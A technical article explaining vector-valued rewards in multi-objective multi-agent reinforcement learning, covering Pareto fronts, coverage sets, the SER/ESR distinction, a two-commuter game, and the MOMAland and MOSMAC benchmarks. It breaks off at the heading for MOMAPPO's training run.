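# Vector-valued rewards in multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning

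## Rewards with several objectives and several agents

In multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to act in a shared environment where success has more than one measure. For example, traffic lights must keep cars moving without making any one queue wait too long, and wind turbines must produce power without wearing out their parts. The field combines multi-agent and multi-objective reinforcement learning, two older fields that developed largely separately. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) still call the overlap comparatively under-explored. The field differs technically from ordinary reinforcement learning in its reward. After each action, each agent receives a list of numbers, one per objective, rather than a single number.

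In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, the agent adjusts its policy to increase the expected return, called the policy's value. With one agent and one objective, this value is a single number, so any two policies can be compared and "the best policy" has a clear meaning.

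### The multi-objective stochastic game

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making*, a survey that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, build on a model with the name multi-objective stochastic game. It has $n \geq 2$ agents, $d \geq 2$ objectives and four components:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of joint actions $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$, where a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ contains one action from each agent;
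- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ when the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$;
- a reward function for each agent, $\mathbf{R}_i : S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d$, whose output is a vector with one entry per objective.

The reward of agent $i$ depends on the whole joint action, so an agent can do exactly what it did yesterday and get a different vector because somebody else changed course. The same holds over the long run. Let $\pi$ be the joint policy, meaning the policies of all agents taken together, and let $\mathbf{r}_{i,t}$ be the reward vector that agent $i$ receives at step $t$. The value vector of agent $i$ is then the expected discounted sum

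$$\mathbf{V}_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{r}_{i,0} + \gamma\, \mathbf{r}_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{r}_{i,2} + \dots \,\big|\, \pi\,\big] \in \mathbb{R}^d .$$

Stacking the agents' reward vectors gives a matrix with one row per agent and one column per objective (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024, *MOMALAND*). The matrix has a single column if there is one objective and a single row if there is one agent. With a team reward, all agents receive the same vector, so the rows are identical and one vector describes the whole outcome.

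Most models in the literature restrict or extend this one. If there is a single state and the agents act once, the result is a multi-objective normal-form game, which can be written as a table. If the agents see only part of the state, each must rely on its own history of observations. Xia and Herrmann combine partial observation with a team reward, the usual setting for cooperative deep learning methods. The framework has also been applied outside robotics and games. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of vector reward for agents in a climate-policy model.

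### Why there is no best action yet

Rădulescu and colleagues motivate the subject with two commuters, X and Y, making the same trip. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time. A train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30. If both choose the taxi, they split the fare. The entries below are [cost, time], with minus signs because both commuters want less of each.

| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
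|---|---|---|
| **X takes the taxi** | X [-10, -10], Y [-10, -10] | X [-20, -10], Y [-5, -30] |
| **X takes the train** | X [-5, -30], Y [-20, -10] | X [-5, -30], Y [-5, -30] |

Some of these vectors are easy to rank. A shared taxi is better than a lone one because it costs less and takes just as long. The shared taxi and the train are harder to compare, because the train costs 5 less but takes 20 more units of time, and the table doesn't show how much a unit of time is worth. Vectors have only a partial order, which means that in some pairs neither vector is better than the other. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest value can't choose between the actions in such a pair.

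A utility function $u : \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ maps each vector to a number that expresses how much a user likes it. The most common form is linear, $u(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} = \sum_j w_j v_j$, where the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ has non-negative entries that sum to one. Nonlinear forms are just as natural. For example, a user may require a minimum for one objective and gain nothing from a policy that misses it.

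Applying $u$ to every reward from the start and running an ordinary algorithm works if the user's utility is linear and the weights are known and fixed. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, argue that it is still the wrong default. An engineer typically guesses some weights, trains an agent, dislikes the behaviour and guesses again. Doubling the weight on power output need not double the power, so the effect of each guess is hard to predict, and the engineer ends up making trade-offs that someone else should make. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and lose little torque. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found some better policies. Keeping the values separate also makes behaviour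 easier to diagnose. If a robot breaks a vase, separate estimates of property damage and the risk of hitting the dog are more useful than a drop of 3.451 in a single score.

Having several agents adds another reason to use vector-valued rewards, probably the most important one. Rădulescu and colleagues observe that rewards are properties of the environment, such as minutes and euros, which everyone can measure and agree on. Utilities belong to the users behind the agents, who may disagree, keep their utilities private, or be unable to state them in a form the other agents could use. A single scalar reward combines the measurements with the users' preferences, and no one can separate them afterwards.

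### Pareto dominance and coverage sets

Some policies are poor choices for every user. A vector $\mathbf{v}$ Pareto-dominates $\mathbf{v}'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{v} \succ_P \mathbf{v}' \iff v_j \geq v'_j \text{ for all } j, \text{ and } v_k > v'_k \text{ for some } k .$$

The only assumption about users is that their utility increases monotonically, so more of any objective never makes things worse. No user can therefore prefer a dominated vector to one that dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of vectors left after removing all dominated ones.

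When nobody knows the utility function during training, the sensible output is a set of policies that holds something good for every user who might turn up. This is a coverage set. If $U$ contains the utility functions that users might have and $\Pi$ all admissible joint policies, then $C \subseteq \Pi$ covers $U$ when

$$\max_{\pi \in C} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \quad \text{for every } u \in U .$$

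The less one assumes about $U$, the larger $C$ has to be. A convex coverage set is enough if utilities are linear, but for arbitrary increasing utilities $C$ must generally cover the whole Pareto front.

For example, suppose a team has three joint policies, with value vectors (8, 1), (1, 8) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front. A user with linear utility, who puts weight $w$ on the first objective and $1 - w$ on the second, scores them $1 + 7w$, $8 - 7w$ and 4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 4.5, so no linear user picks (4, 4), and the convex coverage set contains only the other two policies. But a user who needs at least 3 on both objectives would accept only (4, 4).

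A convex coverage set can be sufficient if the team can randomize. If the team tosses a coin before each run to choose between the (8, 1) and (1, 8) policies, its expected vector is (4.5, 4.5), which dominates (4, 4). Hayes and colleagues report more generally that, where stochastic policies are acceptable, mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set of deterministic policies can serve every increasing utility function. Using the convex set can reduce computation, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents and Pareto coverage sets typically grow much faster than convex ones. The agents must share one coin toss, because with separate tosses they will sometimes play mismatched parts of the two policies.

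### Averaging before or after the utility function

The coin toss works only for a user who judges by averages. In any single run the team gets (8, 1) or (1, 8), and never anything near (4.5, 4.5). So a utility function alone does not fix the problem; one also has to decide when to apply it. Write $\mathbf{G} = \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t$ for the return vector of one run, where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector at step $t$. The two options are

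$$\text{SER:}\quad u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid \pi]\big), \qquad\qquad \text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}) \mid \pi\big].$$

Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the return vectors over many runs and then applies the utility function. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results. SER suits a user who will run the policy many times and cares about the average outcome. ESR suits a user who cares about the outcome of each run, such as a patient who will undergo a treatment once. ESR can also suit a user who runs the policy many times. For example, a daily commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival can't make up for late days with early ones, so ESR fits better, while SER suits a daily commuter whose flexible employer allows this.

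Utilities under SER and ESR can differ by as much as the utility function's range allows. Suppose Y always takes the train, and X tosses a coin each morning to choose between taking a taxi alone, [-20, -10], and taking the train, [-5, -30]. The expected vector is [-12.5, -20]. Let X's utility be 1 if the cost is at most 15 and the time at most 20, and 0 otherwise. The coin toss has a utility of 1 under SER, because the averages meet both limits, but 0 under ESR, because every taxi ride is too expensive and every train ride too slow.

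For linear utilities the distinction disappears. Expectation is itself linear, so a fixed weighted sum can move in or out of it freely:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}] = \sum_j w_j\, \mathbb{E}[G_j] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}] .$$

With equal weights, X's two outcomes score -15 and -17.5, which average to -16.25, and the expected vector [-12.5, -20] also scores -16.25. ESR and SER therefore agree when the weights are linear, which partly explains why so many algorithms assume linear weights. With nonlinear utilities, the two can differ. Nonlinear utilities also do not split neatly into a part for the present reward and a part for the future. Under SER, they can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that under every joint policy at least one agent could gain by deviating alone. Most multi-objective reinforcement learning uses SER, while most of the game theory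 on vector payoffs uses ESR, so results from one literature do not always carry over to the other.

### Scoring a set of policies

Algorithms that return a set of policies are hard to compare, because one set may be better in one region of objective space and worse in another. Researchers therefore reduce each set to a single number, most commonly its hypervolume or expected utility.

Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that the set dominates, measured from a fixed bad reference point $\mathbf{z}$:

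$$\mathrm{HV}(F, \mathbf{z}) = \Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v} \in F} \mathrm{Box}(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{z})\Big),$$

where $F$ is the set of value vectors, $\mathrm{Box}(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{z})$ is the box with opposite corners at $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{z}$, and $\Lambda$ measures volume (area, for two objectives). Expected utility assumes linear users, draws weight vectors from a distribution $W$, lets each user choose the best policy in the set and averages their scores:

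$$\mathrm{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim W}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v} \in F} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}\Big].$$

The three vectors from before show how far the measures can diverge. With the reference point at (0, 0), the vectors (8, 1) and (1, 8) dominate an area of 8 + 8 - 1 = 15. Adding (4, 4) raises it to 24, a gain of 60%. If all weights are equally likely, expected utility is 6.25 both before and after the addition, since no user with linear utility prefers the new policy. Moving the reference point to (-10, -10) changes the areas to 275 and 284, so the same policy then adds about 3%.

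Hayes and colleagues criticise hypervolume for related reasons. It does not measure anything a user would recognise as a benefit, one extra policy at the far end of the range can inflate it, and a valuable policy close to existing ones barely changes it. A gain in hypervolume alone is therefore weak evidence that users are better off. Hayes and colleagues prefer measures based on utility. However, expected utility gives no credit for policies that only a user with a nonlinear utility function would choose, and someone has to choose $W$. Felten and colleagues argue that summarising a whole set of policies with any single number introduces bias, and they recommend reporting several measures.

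### Whose reward and whose utility

The problems so far have had one user, but with several agents there may be several users. Rădulescu and colleagues classify these problems by who receives which reward and whose utility is to be maximised. Agents receive either a team reward, which is the same vector for all of them, or individual rewards. Utility has three forms. Under team utility, all agents share one utility function $u$. Under individual utility, each agent $i$ has its own function $u_i$. Under social choice, an outside party, such as a regulator, wants to maximise a welfare function that combines the individual utilities and possibly the reward vectors. The table gives the kind of solution that fits each combination of reward and utility.

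| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | Coverage set | Equilibrium, or a coverage set followed by negotiation | Mechanism design |
| **Individual reward** | Counts as individual utility | Equilibrium, or a coverage set of best responses | Mechanism design |

There are five settings rather than six because agents with different reward vectors have different utilities even if they share the same function $u$.

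Team reward with team utility is the fully cooperative case. In principle, one central controller could choose the joint action and treat the problem as a single-agent one, but the number of joint actions can be very large. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625. The commuters fit this case if they work for an employer who pays both fares and counts both people's time. Adding their vectors gives [-20, -20] for two taxi passengers, [-10, -60] for two train passengers and [-25, -40] for one of each. The first vector dominates the last, so a coverage set needs only "both taxi" and "both train". With weight $w$ on cost, the employer prefers "both taxi" when $w$ is below 4/5.

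Agents that receive the same reward vector can still have different interests. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of friends choosing a holiday together, who all get the same price, beach and museums but argue because they value these things differently. Their survey also restates a theorem by Igarashi and Roijers about agents who form coalitions, where every member of a coalition receives the same reward vector. With one objective, the agents can always be divided into groups so that no set of agents would break away together, but some games with two objectives have no such division, even if all utilities are linear and the agents' weights differ arbitrarily little.

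Agents that share a team reward agree on which joint policies are dominated, but agents with individual rewards may disagree. In the commuting table, the outcome where X rides alone and Y takes the train gives Y an undominated vector, [-5, -30], and X a dominated one, [-20, -10], so X has good reason to rule it out and Y has none. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, describe a version of this with traffic lights at two adjacent junctions. Whether one controller can raise its throughput without being less fair to some queue depends on the signal plan at the other junction. One therefore cannot work out each agent's efficient policies separately and then combine them.

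Under social choice, the designer may change the game, typically through payments that give agents a reason to be truthful and act for the common good. This is called mechanism design. Governments can use it in tenders for road maintenance, where they must weigh cost against traffic delay. But participants must be able to state their utilities exactly, and many people cannot do that for objectives as different as money and time.

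### Solving the commuting game

Once every player has a weight vector, a vector game turns into an ordinary one: Lin and colleagues replace each player's reward vector with its weighted sum and leave the states, actions and transitions alone. For the commuters, let both put weight $w$ on cost and $1 - w$ on time. Utility is then linear, so it makes no difference whether they judge each trip or the monthly average. The table of vectors reduces to three numbers:

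- shared taxi: $-10w - 10(1-w) = -10$
- lone taxi: $-20w - 10(1-w) = -10 - 10w$
- train: $-5w - 30(1-w) = -30 + 25w$

If the other commuter takes the taxi, sharing it is better than taking the train when $-10 > -30 + 25w$, or $w < 4/5$. If the other commuter takes the train, taking the taxi alone is better when $-10 - 10w > -30 + 25w$, or $w < 4/7$. These two thresholds divide the weights into three ranges.

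| Weight on cost | Shared taxi | Lone taxi | Train | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.3$ (below 4/7) | -10 | -13 | -22.5 | Both taxi |
| $w = 0.7$ (between 4/7 and 4/5) | -10 | -17 | -12.5 | Both taxi; both train |
| $w = 0.9$ (above 4/5) | -10 | -19 | -7.5 | Both train |

When the weight is below 4/7, the taxi is a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other commuter does. Above 4/5, the train is dominant. Between these values, each commuter does better by matching the other, so there are two pure equilibria. The same table of vectors therefore gives three different games, depending on the weights.

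In the middle game, at $w = 0.7$, both commuters prefer sharing a taxi, at -10, to both taking the train, at -12.5. But each does better by taking the taxi only if the other takes it with a probability above 9/14, or about 64%. Two learners that start with lower estimates of that probability can settle on the train and stay there, since neither gains by switching alone. The employer from the team version would never choose that outcome at this weight. With a central controller, the only threshold on $w$ is 4/5. The second threshold, at 4/7, appears because the two commuters decide separately.

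The problem is harder when the agents' weights differ. If X has $w = 0.9$ and Y has $w = 0.7$, X takes the train whatever Y does, and Y's best response is to take it too. Y's best choice depends on X's weight, which Y may not know. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) treats this as the central difficulty for agents with private utility functions, since reaching an equilibrium requires each agent to have some model of what the others want and how they will act on it.

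A designer who controls the weights can make use of this sensitivity. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an equilibrium under fixed weights may not be best for the team, and searches for weights whose equilibrium is. In the commuting game, an employer whose true weight on cost is 0.7 could train both agents with a weight of 0.5. The taxi is then dominant, and both agents reach the outcome the employer wanted. A transport authority that cannot change the commuters' weights could change the payoffs, for instance by promising to refund half the fare to anyone who rides alone in a taxi. A lone ride then costs 10, which makes the taxi dominant for every $w$ below 4/5. Both commuters therefore take it, and the authority never has to pay the refund.

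## How environments produce reward vectors: the MOMAland benchmarks

A simulated environment needs code that computes a reward vector after every step, and that code determines which trade-offs the agents can learn. MOMAland, which Felten and colleagues released in 2024, was the first public collection of multi-objective multi-agent environments with a common programming interface. Before that, researchers often had to rebuild an environment from its description in a paper, and small differences between versions could change the results a lot. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains MOMAland along with two widely used single-objective libraries, Gymnasium for one agent and PettingZoo for several. The foundation's *All Environments* page lists 13 MOMAland environments, from drone formations to board games.

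### Splitting a weighted sum

Many single-objective environments already contain several objectives, added together with fixed weights. In Pistonball, 20 pistons stand in a row under a ball and must roll it to the left wall by moving up and down. Each piston is an agent and sees only its own surroundings. Let $\Delta x$ be the distance the ball moves left in one step, $D$ its initial distance from the wall, and $b_i$ a marker that is 1 if piston $i$ is below the ball and 0 otherwise. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pistonball* documentation, piston $i$ receives

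$$r_i = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x \, b_i + (1-\lambda)\Big(\frac{100\,\Delta x}{D} - 0.1\Big).$$

The first part rewards the piston's own contribution. The second rewards the whole team's progress and subtracts a small time penalty. The documentation describes the balance $\lambda$ as apparently critical for learning, but the code on the same page fixes it at 0, with a programmer's comment that it was "a bad idea". Changing the balance requires editing the code.

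The MOMAland version has the same physics but returns the parts separately:

$$\mathbf{R}_i = \Big[\frac{100\,\Delta x}{D},\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x \, b_i,\;\; -0.1\Big].$$

The time penalty stops when the ball reaches the wall. Users can now choose any balance they like and leave the environment alone.

The parts of a sum need not conflict, though. For a piston below the ball, the first two entries are both multiples of $\Delta x$. If the ball starts 690 pixels from the wall, which is typical with 20 pistons, the local entry is always 3.45 times the global one. Moving the ball left quickly is good for all three entries. Felten and colleagues mention one possible conflict, in which a piston might push the ball so that it bounces back and the piston earns the local reward again. They have not seen this happen, and the piston would also lose local reward whenever the ball rolled to the right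 above it.

### Adding a conflicting objective

In MultiWalker, two-legged robots carry a long package on their heads and try to walk to the right without falling. No walker can move the package alone. The original reward combines the package's forward movement with a small penalty for tilting the head. MOMAland adds steadiness as a separate objective. In an ordinary step, walker $i$ receives

$$\mathbf{R}_i = \big[\,c\,\Delta x_{\text{package}} - 5\,\Delta\theta_{\text{head}},\;\; -|\Delta\theta_{\text{package}}|\,\big],$$

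where $c$ is a constant and $\Delta\theta$ is a change in angle. Here the conflict is real, because walking faster shakes the package more. A team that stands still keeps it perfectly steady, so a user who puts all the weight on steadiness may get walkers that go nowhere.

If the package falls, both entries are -100. Repeating the penalty in both entries makes it the same for every user with a linear utility whose weights sum to one, because the weighted sum of (-100, -100) is then always -100. If the penalty were only in the progress entry, a team trained purely for steadiness could drop the package with almost no penalty.

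### One objective per kind of item

In ItemGathering, agents move around a grid, by default 8 by 8, and collect coloured items. Each colour is an objective, and picking up an item adds 1 to the reward vector's entry for its colour. With red, green and yellow items, picking up a green one gives (0, 1, 0). MOMAland builds on a version by Källström and Heintz in which one agent learned while a scripted agent always went for the nearest red item. MOMAland allows any number of learning agents and colours.

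The objectives of collecting different colours conflict only because time and items are limited. A team with enough time to collect everything faces no trade-off, so its Pareto front is a single point. Episode length is therefore part of the problem definition, even though it does not appear in the reward formula.

GemMining works in a similar way, with types of gem in place of colours, but an agent's choice changes the odds for several objectives at once. Each village sends its workers to a mine, and each additional worker there multiplies the chance of finding each type of gem by 1.03. With five workers, a 10% chance becomes about 11.3%. In the suite's version of Connect 4, a player can have a separate objective for each column, which is to hold more tokens there than the opponent. These objectives always conflict because a token dropped in one column can't be used in another. Adding the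 objectives of winning and winning quickly would give 22 objectives on the largest board, although Felten and colleagues list a maximum of 20.

### Measuring the whole group

The CrazyRL environments need a different kind of reward. A swarm of drones must surround a target without crowding together, and no drone can be far from the others by itself. Let $\mathbf{p}_i^t$ be the position of drone $i$ at step $t$ and $\mathbf{g}^t$ that of the target. With $n$ drones, the two entries are

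$$R_i^1 = \|\mathbf{p}_i^{t-1} - \mathbf{g}^{t-1}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{p}_i^{t} - \mathbf{g}^{t-1}\|^2, \qquad R_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\|\mathbf{p}_i^{t} - \mathbf{p}_j^{t}\|^2 .$$

The first component of each drone's reward vector measures how much closer the drone has come to the target, and the second is its average squared distance from the other drones. The environment adds up the vectors of all drones and gives each drone the total. The target stays still in one version, flies in a straight line in another, and in the third moves away from the drones' average position to escape.

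The first entry rewards the reduction in distance to the target because Felten and colleagues found that the simpler choice, minus the distance itself, could hurt learning with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a fixed target and no discounting, the intermediate distances cancel when the approach rewards are added up, leaving only the difference between the initial and final squared distances. The drones earn the spread reward again at every step.

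Suppose two drones start 5 units from a fixed target and spend 100 steps on opposite sides of it, at a distance of either 2 or 4. Ignoring the flight there, their team returns are:

| Formation | Approach | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Tight (distance 2) | 42 | 3,200 |
| Loose (distance 4) | 18 | 12,800 |

A user with a linear utility prefers the tight formation only if the weight on approach is above 0.9975. If the episode lasts 10 steps instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 0.976. Equal weights therefore don't mean that approach and spread matter equally, and a user with the same weights can prefer a different formation when the episode length changes.

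### Switching between team and individual reward

For eight of the 13 environments, Felten and colleagues list both team and individual reward as options. Switching between them changes the reward function but not the states, actions or transitions. In ItemGathering, if two agents stand next to the same red item and one takes it, individual reward gives that agent (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 0, 0), so each has a reason to take the item first. With team reward, both receive (1, 0, 0) regardless of which agent takes it.

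Switching ItemGathering from individual to team reward changes its formal model from a multi-objective stochastic game to a multi-objective multi-agent Markov decision process, the cooperative special case. The typical solution changes from an equilibrium to a coverage set. If agents see only part of the state, the same switch turns a partially observable game into the cooperative model that Xia and Herrmann use. MOMAland's beach problem, where tourists choose a section of the beach, can also use either individual or team reward.

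Agents can share an aim and still have individual rewards. The pistons share the goal of moving the ball to the wall, but their local entries differ, so formally their rewards are individual. Conversely, agents with a team reward can have different utilities, like the friends choosing a holiday. An example in the Farama Foundation's *AEC* documentation gives three walkers the weight vectors (0.7, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). The first walker's weights favor progress, and the third's favor steadiness.

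### What a program receives

MOMAland follows PettingZoo's interface closely and changes little besides the reward. When all agents act at once, a program passes in a dictionary with one action per agent and gets back several dictionaries, including one for observations and one for rewards. In PettingZoo, each agent's reward is a number. In MOMAland it is an array, such as the following (with invented values):

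```python
{
    "walker_0": array([0.21, -0.004]),
    "walker_1": array([0.18, -0.004]),
    "walker_2": array([0.19, -0.004]),
}
```

This is the reward matrix from the formal model. Board games have a turn-based interface, which returns one agent's array at a time. Anyone who adds an environment must also declare the shape of each agent's reward vector, as the Farama Foundation's *Making a Custom Environment* guide explains, so that an algorithm can look up the number of objectives.

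Few algorithms can use the whole matrix, so the library includes wrappers, small programs that change what passes between an environment and an algorithm. `LinearizeReward` replaces each agent's vector with its weighted sum, so that ordinary multi-agent algorithms can run. `CentraliseAgent` adds or averages all agents' vectors and treats the team as one large agent, so that single-agent multi-objective algorithms can run. Both wrappers lose information. The table shows four possible results for agents A and B, who collect red and green items for individual rewards, with each colour weighted 0.5.

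| What happens | A's and B's vectors | After weighting | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialises in a colour | (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 2 and 2 | (4, 4) |
| Each collects both colours | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | (4, 4) |
| A does all the work | (4, 4) and (0, 0) | 4 and 0 | (4, 4) |
| Both collect only red | (4, 0) and (4, 0) | 2 and 2 | (8, 0) |

After weighting, an algorithm cannot distinguish a balanced collection from an all-red one. Merging the agents' vectors also removes the information about whether they shared the work, so the algorithm cannot account for fairness between them. By default, the wrapper merges the vectors by adding them. With team reward the vectors are identical, so their sum is the team reward multiplied by the number of agents, while averaging them gives the team reward itself.

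`NormalizeReward` keeps the reward as a vector but rescales one entry for one agent, dividing it by the running standard deviation of that agent's discounted sum of past rewards for that objective. This makes large and small entries comparable but discards their units. If $\sigma_j$ is the current divisor for objective $j$, a weight $w_j$ on the normalised reward acts like a weight $w_j/\sigma_j$ on the original one. The divisor changes during training, so the trade-off between objectives changes even if the user's weights stay fixed. The Farama Foundation's *Wrappers and Utils* page warns that the scaling depends on past trajectories and will be wrong just after a change of policy.

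Rare rewards make this worse. Suppose an agent goes 10,000 steps without a red item and then finds one. The calculation in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for momaland.utils.parallel_wrappers* then gives a running variance of about 1/10,000, so the reward of 1 becomes about 100. A second red item a few hundred steps later would be worth only about 14. With individual rewards, two agents can also get different amounts for the same kind of item because one of them has found fewer.

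### Choices that remain with the designer

Returning a vector postpones the choice of weights, but the designer still influences the result, most basically by choosing which objectives to include. The drones' vectors contain nothing about battery use, so no choice of weights will produce a swarm that saves power. Adding every conceivable objective creates other problems, because the number of undominated policies tends to grow and the user has another weight to set for each new objective.

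The scale of each reward entry is an easy choice to overlook. For PistonBall, the Farama Foundation gives a range of -87,900 to 100 for the global entry and -0.1 to 0 for the time penalty. Weights that sum to one show the relative importance of the entries only if the entries have comparable sizes. MO-Walker2D, a single-agent environment from a sister library, has one entry for running speed and one for the effort of moving the joints. According to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* page, weights of 1 and 0.001 reproduce the original scalar reward. A researcher who tries 20 evenly spaced weightings, from all speed to all effort, would put either nothing or more than 5% on effort and miss the original trade-off, which puts about 0.1% on it.

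Redundant objectives also distort weights. If two of three entries measure the same thing, equal weights give that thing two thirds of the total. The suite's board games contain a milder case, with one objective for winning and another for winning quickly. Winning quickly requires winning, so weighting the two equally puts extra weight on victory. Some redundancy can still help learning. The pistons' local entry adds no new goal, but it gives each piston a more direct signal about its own actions.

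Designers also have to decide when rewards arrive. In the suite's version of the board game Breakthrough, a player wins at most once per game but can capture pieces throughout. An algorithm therefore gets much more feedback about captures than about winning, and may learn to capture pieces before it learns to win. Thakar's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards*, studies problems that combine rare rewards with several objectives. Timing can also change the Pareto front. In the original beach problem, rewards arrived at every step, so a longer episode moved the front. Felten and colleagues now give rewards only at the last step.

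### MOSMAC and long sequences of tasks

Most of MOMAland's environments set one fairly self-contained task. MOSMAC tests what happens when tasks follow one another. It extends the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular single-objective benchmark in which a team of units from the video game StarCraft II fights computer-controlled enemies. An early version by Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2024) had two objectives, combat and navigation, which a single weight combined into one reward. Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2025), in *MOSMAC*, added safety as an optional third. Their team reward has the entries

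$$\Big[\sum_i (\text{damage}_i + \text{kills}_i),\;\; -\sum_i (\text{harm}_i + \text{death}_i),\;\; \sum_i \text{approach}_i\Big],$$

where the sums run over the team's units and "approach" rewards a unit for getting closer to the target position. The units also receive a bonus for occupying that position. This bonus lies outside the vector, so the user's weights have no effect on it.

In the short scenarios, the team must reach one position within 50 or 100 steps. In the long ones, it must visit a series of positions on a much larger map, and the next target appears only after every unit has reached the current one. QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, won 97% of short episodes with four tanks on each side, but only 5% of long episodes on flat ground and under 1% on rough terrain. None of the other eight algorithms reached 2% in either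 long scenario.

Geng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of long episodes to the order in which the rewards arrive. The units at first receive almost only navigation rewards, and combat rewards come later and in smaller amounts. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the task also became harder with each additional target in scenarios without enemies, where navigation is the only source of reward. Long sequences are difficult even with one objective, and MOSMAC's results do not show how much difficulty the second objective adds.

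The short scenarios offer better evidence that the choice of objectives matters. With 12 tanks on each side and equal weights on combat and navigation, QMIX won 88% of episodes, while MAA2C, whose critic uses information from all agents during training, won none. Adding safety, again with equal weights, reduced QMIX's win rate to 12% and raised MAA2C's to 98%, so the choice of reward vector reversed their ranking. The result also fits poorly with Geng and colleagues' conclusion that independent learners do better than centralised ones on tasks like these, since a centralised algorithm did best with three objectives. With only safety and navigation, the agents received too little reward to learn from.

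It is less clear how much combat and navigation conflict in MOSMAC. Training QMIX with five weightings instead of one raised its hypervolume in the 12-tank scenario by less than 0.1%. Hypervolume can miss useful policies, but such a small gain suggests that fighting well and reaching the target conflict little in that scenario. MOSMAC may therefore be a harder test of planning and coordination than of trade-offs.

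### The suite in 2026

Researchers in the field routinely cite MOMAland and MOSMAC but do not consistently test their methods on them. Xia and Herrmann, for example, cite both as standardised benchmarks that support broader evaluation, but test their own method on a multi-objective version of a particle environment, in which simple agents move around a plane. Other researchers use MOMAland alongside environments they have built themselves. MOMAland was meant to make results from different papers easier to compare, but comparison remains hard because the test environments still vary.

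Development has also been slow. The documentation lists the same 13 environments as the 2024 paper. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 99 stars and five releases for the library, with no code changes in the previous ten months. The documentation also has errors in its descriptions of reward vectors. The Farama Foundation's overview page lists one objective per agent for PistonBall, but the code returns three entries. The foundation's *MO-MultiwalkerStability* page gives a range of about -0.016 to 0 for steadiness, which leaves out the penalty of -100 for dropping the package. An algorithm that used this range to scale its rewards would produce a value far outside the intended scale when the package fell.

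Felten and colleagues acknowledge that the true Pareto front is unknown for most of MOMAland's environments, which is probably the suite's largest scientific gap. Researchers can show that one algorithm finds better policies than another, but not how far either is from the best possible set. The suite also has no games in which agents hold private information about their own type, and Felten and colleagues have asked for more environments with random dynamics, where the choice between SER and ESR would matter more.

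## Training one team per weighting: MOMAPPO

The environments in MOMAland give each agent a vector of rewards, but most cooperative multi-agent algorithms learn from a single number. MOMAPPO handles this by training a team on a weighted sum of the rewards, then training new teams from scratch with other weights until there are enough to choose from. Felten and colleagues published it with the benchmarks as a baseline. It suits the fully cooperative case, in which the agents share a team reward and the user has a linear utility whose weights are unknown during training.

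### The algorithm step by step

MOMAPPO starts with an empty set of teams and goes through the same steps for each weight vector:

1. Choose a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. The vectors can be evenly spaced, random, or chosen in light of the teams found so far.
2. Normalise the rewards, dividing each entry by a running standard deviation so that no objective dominates merely because of its units.
3. Replace each normalised reward vector with its weighted sum.
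4. Train a team on these scalar rewards with MAPPO, an ordinary multi-agent algorithm, for a fixed number of steps.
5. Run the trained team in the original environment, with neither normalisation nor weights, to estimate its value vector.
6. Keep the team if no stored team dominates it.

Two of the library's wrappers carry out steps 2 and 3. The published pseudocode only checks whether a stored team dominates the new one. To return only undominated teams, a program must also delete any stored team that the new one dominates.

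The learner in step 4 trains on a scalar reward. MOMAPPO handles the multiple objectives only outside the training run, by choosing the weights and comparing the finished teams.

### What happens inside a training run

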